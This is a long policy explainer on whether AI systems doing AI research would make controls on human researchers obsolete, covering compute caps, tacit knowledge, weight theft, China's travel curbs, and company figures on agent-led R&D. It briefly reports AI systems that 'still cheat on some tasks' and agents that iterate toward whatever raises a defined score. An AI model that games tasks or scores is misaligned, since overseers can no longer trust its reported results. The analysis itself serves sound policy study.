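# Does automated AI research make controls on human AI researchers obsolete?

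## What are controls on AI researchers meant to do, and why might automation end the need for them?

Controls on AI researchers are legal limits on what they may work on, publish or disclose, and on where they may go, and the monitoring that enforces those limits. Most have not yet been put into practice. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) described attempts to monitor or steer research into AI methods as uncommon, and attributed this to political and practical obstacles, including worries about innovation.

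Controls on AI researchers usually come as part of an exclusive development regime, in which only a sanctioned project or coalition may advance frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), or nobody may for a time. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a worldwide ban on anyone else developing it. The laboratory's scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison terms, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt frontier AI development for everyone and ban some AI research.

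Progress in AI has put the usefulness of these controls in doubt. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, though the systems still cheat on some tasks and get stuck on others. If AI systems come to do most of the research as well, someone outside the sanctioned project may need a capable model and chips instead of experienced researchers. Limits on researchers might then do little to prevent unsanctioned research.

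### Why some proposals restrict research as well as chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) follows the usual breakdown of AI progress into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the chips, software and data centres. Data is the material a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into a working system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines training as the process in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine its outputs. Inference means running the model to get outputs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without having to train it.

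Would-be regulators favor controls on compute because it is physical. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that chips are easy to detect and that cloud companies already track large jobs. They therefore proposed outlawing any training run outside the consortium that exceeds a threshold, and suggested setting it at 10^24 operations.

Methods improve, but the threshold stays fixed. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and Barnett collects estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. If a system takes C chips today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the same system takes C/g^t chips after t years. With C = 10,000 and g = 3, it takes about 41 chips after five years. With g = 60, it takes fewer than three after two years. These calculations assume the same kind of chip, the same length of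 training run, and continued research, which a research ban would be meant to prevent.

To address this problem, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold as methods improve. This helps for a while, but each reduction brings smaller clusters under surveillance, and eventually ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. They also name two dangers that a falling threshold handles badly. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The second is that some approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here.

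A cap on chips could still be enough on its own if it denied researchers the hardware they need for experiments. To see whether it would, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to the main stage of training that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their day. He then estimated from the original papers how much computing each improvement had taken. A cap of eight H100s (the Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick) would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still occupy a lot of hardware.

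This count probably understates the compute that research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, later checks at full scale and private work at closed companies, and it gives a minor trick the same weight as the transformer. Requirements were also growing. On the trend Barnett found, the median innovation of 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might have some effect, but he thinks caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also concluded that language models would keep improving through better methods even under the strictest compute controls. If so, a regime that wants to stop progress has to control the people who find those methods.

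### What the controls withhold

Those people have know-how, meaning everything beyond chips and data that a team needs to build a frontier model: methods, code, judgement and practical skill. Some of this know-how consists of algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training or running a model more effective and can be stated briefly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, compared such secrets to those of trading firms in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He reports hearing from several people that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

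Other know-how is harder to transfer in that way. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) located it in "people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They defined explicit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as what people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". Drawing on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections, they argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, they concluded, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them.

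Controls on AI researchers rely on a similar scarcity. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier development at perhaps tens of thousands, based on estimates that range from thousands, for the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if one counts every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. If the group is at the small end of that range, a government can interview its members and review what they publish. As Barnett points out, it would also struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed, and that helps its rivals trust it. Criminal penalties could also deter research, and Scher guesses that they would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but says the figure is speculative and depends on credible enforcement.

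### The obsolescence argument

In 2024, Aschenbrenner came close to the argument that automation makes controls on researchers obsolete. Writing about Chinese espionage against American laboratories in *Lock Down the Labs*, he said that stealing the weights of GPT-4 without the recipe behind the model would not help a rival much. But with the weights of a model that could do AI research, China could automate the research itself, "even if they had previously been way behind". He still wanted more controls on people. He estimated that only dozens of people at a given laboratory truly need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and he proposed to vet them, separate them from one another and monitor them intensively.

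Two years later Scher applied the point to a halt, writing that a secret project needs both human experts and compute until AI systems are good enough at AI research, after which "only compute is needed". In August 2026 Barnett wrote that once AI systems can automate AI research, restrictions focused on human researchers would be "far less effective". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where the draft halt of 2025 also originated, and both think a halt would need restrictions on research. They have no obvious reason to play down such restrictions, though they do have a reason to stress how much automation would change, because they want governments to act before it arrives.

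The strongest form of the argument is that controls on researchers work because skill is scarce, slow to grow and tied to particular people, and that a research-capable model, one that can do most of the work of AI research and development with little expert help, would end all three conditions. Human researchers take years to train, whereas the number of artificial ones grows with the supply of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if effective compute (hardware and efficiency taken together) keeps growing about tenfold a year, it would take a little over a year to be able to run eighteen times as many of them at the same cost. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take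 up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi could find only in people would then be in a file that could be copied without any contact between people. A government could interview every machine learning expert alive, get an honest answer from each, and still miss a covert project that employed none of them.

For this to make controls on researchers pointless, three things have to be true:

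1. Substitution: models can supply the skill that only experienced people have now.
2. Access: outsiders can obtain such models and the chips to run them.
3. No other function: controls on people serve only to withhold skill.

The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold. In that case, the controls withhold nothing an outsider needs and have no other function.

The formal model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI development as a continuum of research tasks, each either human-only or open to automation, with labour supplied by human researchers and copies of a frontier model. Full substitution means that no human-only tasks remain. If even one essential task is still human-only, an outsider has to find a person who can do it, and controls on people can still get in the way. With partial substitution, a project that once needed a hundred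 experts might need only five. That makes it much easier to hide, but also more vulnerable to any one of them refusing to take part or revealing the project.

Suppose an AI can fully replace human researchers, but it runs only in the guarded data centres of the sanctioned project. An outsider without access to it may have some chips but still needs skilled people, just as before the AI was built. Scher recognises this elsewhere in the same paper, saying that under most plausible regimes, automating forbidden research would require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable AI. The claim that "only compute is needed" therefore assumes that the outsider already has the weights. An outsider could download them if the developer releases them openly, or steal them. Another option is distillation, which means training a different model on the AI's outputs so that it acquires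 some of the AI's abilities. A state with a secret data centre can attempt a theft, while an academic working alone probably has to wait for a release.

Someone who has a model's weights but very little hardware can run only a few copies of the model and test only a few of the ideas those copies produce. Going by Barnett's count of past innovations, a handful of gifted people with eight H100s might still find something useful. An outsider who is short of chips can therefore gain more from human experts than from leaked weights.

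The claim that controls on people have no other function is the easiest to overlook, because neither Scher nor Barnett states it. Even if models can do all the research and outsiders have both weights and chips, somebody must still decide to start the project, house the hardware and pay for the electricity, and such people sometimes tell others about it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Rules that produce witnesses would therefore still help with detection after research skill had become easy to obtain. Staff of the authorized project could also steal its weights, so vetting them helps keep the model from outsiders.

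### Obsolete, or less important

Controls on researchers can become less important than controls on models without becoming obsolete. Let p0 be the chance that a covert project succeeds when a regime controls models and chips but not researchers, and p1 the chance when it controls researchers as well. Controls on researchers are obsolete if p0 = p1. They are merely less important than controls on models if p0 − p1 is above zero but smaller than the reduction from controls on models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guarding the weights cuts the chance of success from 40 percent to 15 percent, and that controls on researchers then cut it to 12 percent. Guarding the weights reduces the risk far more, but controls on researchers still remove a fifth of what remains.

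Whether that fifth is worth having depends on the harm the controls could do. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use verification systems for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government might reasonably abolish controls that still do some good, or keep weak ones if it fears the outcome they are meant to prevent enough.

Barnett's phrase "far less effective" amounts to saying that controls on researchers would become less important. Scher's claim is stronger, but it concerns what a project needs to do research and leaves open what else a regime gains by monitoring people. The claim that controls would become fully obsolete goes further than either, and it fails if any one of its premises is false. The claim that they would become less important is easier to support. If a model does most of the research and reaches some outsiders, guarding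 its weights is already more urgent than controlling most researchers' careers.

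## Who or what holds frontier AI know-how today?

Controls on researchers can withhold only know-how that an outsider would have to get from people. Frontier AI companies also keep know-how in internal code and documents, publish some of it in papers, and produce model weights with abilities nobody at the company could write down. Know-how in these different forms leaks in different ways and goes out of date at different rates.

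### People, code, papers and weights

People judge which ideas deserve a large share of the chips. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas look good in small experiments but do poorly in large ones, and research which found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. Someone who has watched large training runs succeed and fail has therefore learned things that an equally clever outsider could learn only by paying for similar runs.

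This kind of know-how leaks when people change jobs, emigrate or talk too freely. Some of it soon becomes outdated as better methods replace the ones a departing researcher remembers. A feel for how to run experiments probably lasts for years, as long as the researcher keeps practising on current systems.

Internal code and documents contain the exact methods and much of the history behind them. Scher points out that research often leaves a paper trail because it is hard and researchers benefit from writing things down. He suggests that inspectors could ask a company for its meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs. A spy would want the same records, since they include failed experiments that a rival could then avoid repeating. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state, and he notes that algorithmic secrets are often so small that they are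 hard to protect anyway.

A stolen method is valuable only until outsiders find an equivalent. Scher estimates that the open-source community's knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He concludes that securing today's algorithms would delay a covert project at first but would give no lasting assurance that it was still behind. But the lag is an average, and outsiders may take far longer to rediscover some secrets than others.

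Published papers have already reached everyone who wants them, so a government can only stop new ones. The American precedent for this is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because computer scientists do some of their work in code repositories that anyone can read.

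Model weights are an unusual store of know-how because their holder can use a skill without learning it. Others can obtain weights through theft or open release, and can partly reproduce a model's abilities through distillation. A copy keeps its abilities but falls behind as companies train better models. A model that can do AI research might not fall behind in this way, because even an old copy could work out newer methods if it had enough chips.

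### What written knowledge leaves out

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a spy cannot replace a research team just by copying its files. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their 1995 study, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They were among the most sophisticated physicists in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Some of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the case does not show how much was due to missing skill.

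Britain's atomic bomb programme complicates the idea that people take their skills with them when they move. Several British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain began by trying to copy the bomb it produced. The work still took longer than the Manhattan Project and led to a significantly different design. A plausible explanation is that each returning scientist knew only part of what several thousand staff at Los Alamos had known between them. This is somewhat reassuring if the concern is one researcher leaving, but a group that left together would be more of a problem.

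By the 1990s the American weapons laboratories had put much of what they knew into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs did not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was shrinking fast as people retired.

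Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes evidence on the other side. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three postdoctoral physicists to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified information. Livermore picked them because they knew nothing about the subject, and they produced a design. But they only had to design the weapon on paper, which left out most of the engineering that had delayed the Soviet and British projects. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledged that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

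### How much of this carries over to AI

AI research involves less of the craft that slowed the bomb-makers. Soviet engineers had Fuchs's measurements and still had to develop the manufacturing skills from scratch. A training program copied from one data centre will run in another that has the same chips and supporting software. AI research also leaves better records than workshop manufacturing does, because researchers make most of their decisions by editing files and launching jobs on a computer. A newcomer who inherits those records can rerun an old experiment and check whether the result is the same.

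The records still leave gaps, because they show what someone tried and what happened but often omit why an experienced colleague distrusted a promising result or stopped a run early. Trial and error can fill these gaps with little compute in small experiments, but it takes a great deal in large ones, where Scher's practitioners find that promising ideas fail. The most important tacit knowledge in AI is therefore probably the judgement needed to move past the frontier. A team that only wants to reproduce last year's methods needs less of it, much as the builders of a crude bomb needed less than the designers of a modern warhead.

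People can also pick up this skill faster than the nuclear comparison implies. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that much of China's top AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT less than four years earlier, mostly at big technology companies and private startups. Many of these people presumably had long training in related fields, so this doesn't show how long it takes to train a researcher from scratch. It does suggest that a country with plenty of good engineers can produce frontier researchers within a few years, without waiting for an earlier generation of experts to train them.

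For the same reason, a halt of a few years would not make anyone forget how to build frontier AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind the loss of an entire generation of designers with no successors. Scher and colleagues do contemplate a halt that might last decades, long enough for human skill to fade, but old code and weights would remain unless someone destroyed them. Similarly, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a weapons complex, which also requires dismantling its materials and institutions.

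### How many people matter

Monitoring researchers is practical only if there are few enough of them. Scher and colleagues built a very wide range from several rough counts, and their figure of tens of thousands reflects a judgement about where in that range to set the cutoff.

They began with the contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six leading models:

| Model | Contributors |
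|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

The total is rounded up to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to be counted and other companies may also have the talent. Attendance at the top AI conferences gives a wider figure of about 70,000. For hardware, the combined workforces of companies such as TSMC, Nvidia and Samsung come to 896,000, though the same analysis suggests that the crucial researchers among them may number only a few thousand. The highest figures, for anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, are based on the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million students who had taken a well-known introductory course.

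The count of 5,000 could be too high or too low. Someone who worked on Gemini and then moved to OpenAI might appear on both lists, and the lists may include people who contributed no research. They also leave out people who have since joined the field and former employees who could return to it. The estimate of tens of thousands falls between the number of company staff and the number of conference attendees. That seems a sensible group in which to look for people who could become important to a covert project but are not important to a company today.

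Companies would trust far fewer people to lead a project. In a 2025 interview that Scher and colleagues cite, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the huge compute budget that a frontier model requires. This was one executive's impression of whom a cautious employer would choose, and a government running a secret project might have to accept people whom such an employer would not.

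It is hard to tell who counts as a researcher, even inside a known AI company. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) used staff profiles to estimate the number of machine learning researchers at various organisations. For Mistral AI, the French developer, its central estimate was 27 people out of 440, with a range of 12 to 57. Six separate methods, three of them using language models, had given counts from 32 to 100. A regulator that used such profiles to compile a register of researchers would be unsure whom to include, and a covert project would have reason to hire people missing from the register.

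### What governments and companies reveal by their conduct

China has gone furthest in treating AI researchers as assets to keep at home. For years it had restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* traces the extension of these controls to private AI companies back to March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because of concerns about leaks, theft and poaching. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission to go.

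By May 2026, leading AI staff at private Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The authorities chose people by their importance to the country rather than simply by seniority or employer. Wider exit rules followed on 15 September. Citizens who violate the rules on importing and exporting technology can now be banned from leaving China, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would not know how far the rules reach until China applied them.

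The latest step became public on 28 September, when Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add more over time. Both Bloomberg reports relied on unnamed sources, and the ministry concerned did not respond to requests for comment, so the number of people affected is unknown.

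Competition for talent helps explain the timing. Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, and the deal set off a backlash in China over the loss of technology and talent. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during its investigation. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the travel curbs were not necessarily a response to the deal. The price covered Manus's product and business as well as its staff, so it is a poor guide to what researchers are worth.

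Governments have competed for weapons scientists in much the same way, sometimes by offering inducements. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War and, in 1992, offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology. In 1994 a new international centre began supporting peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear researchers so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. An exclusive regime that put thousands of AI researchers out of work might need something similar.

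All this shows that governments and companies believe skilled people are scarce and worth keeping from rivals, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Beijing already had ways to restrict travel and could easily extend them, so it might have acted on only a modest suspicion that losing researchers mattered. It may also care more about what researchers could disclose than about the work they could do for an American employer. No public evidence shows that the travel restrictions have reduced leaks, and they could shrink the talent pool they are meant to protect. Bloomberg noted that engineers with international ambitions may now leave earlier in their careers.

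American policy has concentrated on chips. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Washington began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and later barred Chinese companies from obtaining them through overseas affiliates. Some American rules do cover people, since American organisations need a licence to share controlled technology with foreign nationals, even within the United States. The two governments probably emphasise different controls because they can withhold different things. China depends on foreign chips, and American companies would happily hire Chinese researchers. Neither policy is evidence of which input matters more to progress, let alone which will matter more once models do most of the research.

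### Do the people still understand the work?

While Beijing tightened its controls on researchers, the leading American companies were giving more of their researchers' work to models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this puts human understanding at risk. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. If the people who approve that code no longer understand it, people no longer hold all of the companies' know-how.

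The best evidence they cite that AI use weakens understanding comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, published earlier in 2026. Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood its concepts less well than those who didn't, and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they were not significantly faster either. But they were learning something new, and an experienced researcher who delegates work on a familiar system may lose much less understanding.

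Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that the volume of code had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen, and that this number was far lower for accounts run as automated fleets. This is evidence of thinner review, which could lead to poorer understanding but is not the same as it. Reviewers may write less because automated checks now catch routine mistakes, or because much of the additional code is simple. The closed companies may also review their code differently from open-source volunteers.

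Their evidence from inside the companies consists of remarks by staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of work done by models. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These remarks show that some staff have this problem but not how common it is, because people who feel they have lost track are more likely to say something striking about it than people who feel fine.

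The claim that the companies are systematically losing understanding is therefore still a conjecture, though a reasonable one. To test it, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could not use AI to answer. At least one person would have to show adequate understanding of each important aspect of the work. If no one could, the company would have to delay any release that depended on the work until the team had corrected the problem.

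A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, and auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99 percent chance takes 17 audits if f is 25 percent and 90 if f is 5 percent. One failure would not establish how common failures are, and the proposal includes no evidence yet that examiners can reliably tell real understanding from a well-rehearsed answer. The audits would also not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, and some of what a frontier model can do rests on know-how that no person ever had.

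If researchers are coming to understand less of their own work, controls on them contain less of the know-how. A researcher who has directed a model without following its work would be less useful to a covert project that lacked the model. The code and logs would remain on the company's servers, and the ability to continue the work would lie partly in the model's weights. There might also be fewer people who can still tell a sound result from a merely plausible one, and they would then be more valuable to a rival than researchers are now.

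Automating AI research affects algorithmic secrets less, because a person can pass on a method without understanding the code that implements it. Someone who has never read the training code may still know which change made it work, and can explain that change to a competitor. Rules against disclosure could therefore stay useful for longer than rules meant to keep skilled researchers from working for rivals.

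## How much AI research can AI systems do without expert humans?

Controls on researchers would no longer limit access to skill if AI systems could supply the judgement that people gain through practice. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, could complete a good deal of engineering inside a leading AI company without help. They were less reliable at deciding what to study and at telling sound results from flawed ones. Most measurements also come from companies where experts choose the agents' tasks and correct their mistakes, and a covert project might have no such experts.

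### From choosing a question to scaling up

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, divides AI research between two jobs that most frontier companies have. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding.

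OpenAI has since published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, using data up to October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give further figures from it.

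| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and some of the narrower tasks may fall within them.

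People still choose most of the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, sorted the agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. Staff told the company that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind two of its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers who worked on safety or on the later stages of training said people had come up with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first and largest stage had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

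Models can already help choose between ideas that someone else has proposed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. This is a narrower skill than coming up with ideas worth trying, but companies pay experienced researchers partly for it, because rejecting a bad idea early saves an experiment.

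Agents are weaker at designing experiments. TechRadar lists experiment planning among their remaining difficulties, along with research judgement and software quality. Agents are also weak at building the environments in which models practise tasks, but one company employee at the 2025 workshop said he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand, far more than he could have made himself. A low success rate is tolerable when attempts take few resources and someone can discard the failures. At a 29 percent success rate, producing a thousand working environments would take about 3,400 attempts and a reliable way to identify the roughly 2,400 failures.

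By the same reasoning, a company can have models write nearly all its code even if they often fail alone, because its engineers break up the job, reject bad attempts and ask again. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. At OpenAI, however, agents working alone succeeded at only a quarter of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

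Agents are good at monitoring training runs but much worse at launching them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that people who monitor large runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise, so a high average success rate may hide failures in the largest runs, where mistakes are most expensive. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

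Even so, agents seem to be replacing some of the help researchers used to get from one another. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also dropped in one of the main internal channels for technical questions, and as far as the company knows, those questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This matters for controls on researchers because newcomers learn much of the craft by asking such questions.

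Judging results is harder to delegate to AI agents. Agents complete 58 percent of analysis tasks unaided, but according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. OpenAI's staff believe they are still better than the agents at assessing code, data and scientific writing. They have an interest in believing this, but they also see more of the agents' failures than anyone else.

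The last step is to decide which results justify a much larger run. At OpenAI, people make that decision and also decide whether to pause or deploy a system. A company makes very few choices of this size, so it will struggle to measure whether an agent could make them equally well.

### What the companies' headline figures mean

Anthropic's broadest measure of automation is its R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

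In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Under the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote, the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" even when Claude leads, so the 26 percent is not the share of research that Claude can do without experts. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where no human is needed.

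Anthropic also used Claude to produce the index. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research and development activities, a second looked into how staff had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution, according to *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The same upward bias in February and August would not by itself produce such a steep rise, but it could make the level too high. The rating system might also have given AI more credit in August because staff wrote documents with more AI help.

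In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still define the tasks and direct the work, which is consistent with the finding that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

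OpenAI's later figures are for agents working without that help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. As the agents improved, researchers may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success for its September figures and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks are also harder, the published rates are too high for research as a whole.

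None of this measures how much faster the field is moving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company had earlier estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised its researchers' productivity about ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster and that a fortyfold speed-up would have a much larger effect.

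A simple calculation shows how far apart these positions are. If AI does a share f of the work without using any human time, and the rest takes as long as before, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With f at 26 percent, the factor is 1.35. A factor of five requires f to reach 80 percent, and a factor of forty requires 97.5 percent. The 1.35 figure is only a rough illustration, because the index counts activities rather than hours and Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead. But it shows why AI can lead a quarter of the work without transforming the pace of research.

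OpenAI got similar results when it asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the first answer implies that staff think agents multiply each person's output by about 1/0.6, or 1.7. This is a large gain, but the team would still need most of its people.

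Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation organisation METR criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. That possibility matters here because a covert project could manage with fewer experts long before it could do without them.

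### Experiments on whole projects

A system that can do each step of research may still fail to combine them into a complete piece of work. Chan and colleagues describe a system, presented in Nature by Lu and colleagues in March 2026, that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, though workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the main conference. Passing review is also a modest goal compared with advancing the frontier, which requires a method that improves large models.

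In another experiment, AI agents did much better than people on a safety problem known as weak-to-strong supervision. Here a weaker model's judgements serve to train a stronger one, and the aim is for the student to outperform its teacher. Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

The gap is the difference between the weak teacher's performance and that of the stronger model when it learns from correct answers, and the score is how much of this gap the student recovers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents recovered 97 percent of the gap, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. This is impressive, but people had already chosen the problem and defined the score. With a score to aim at, agents can try many variations and keep whatever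 raises it.

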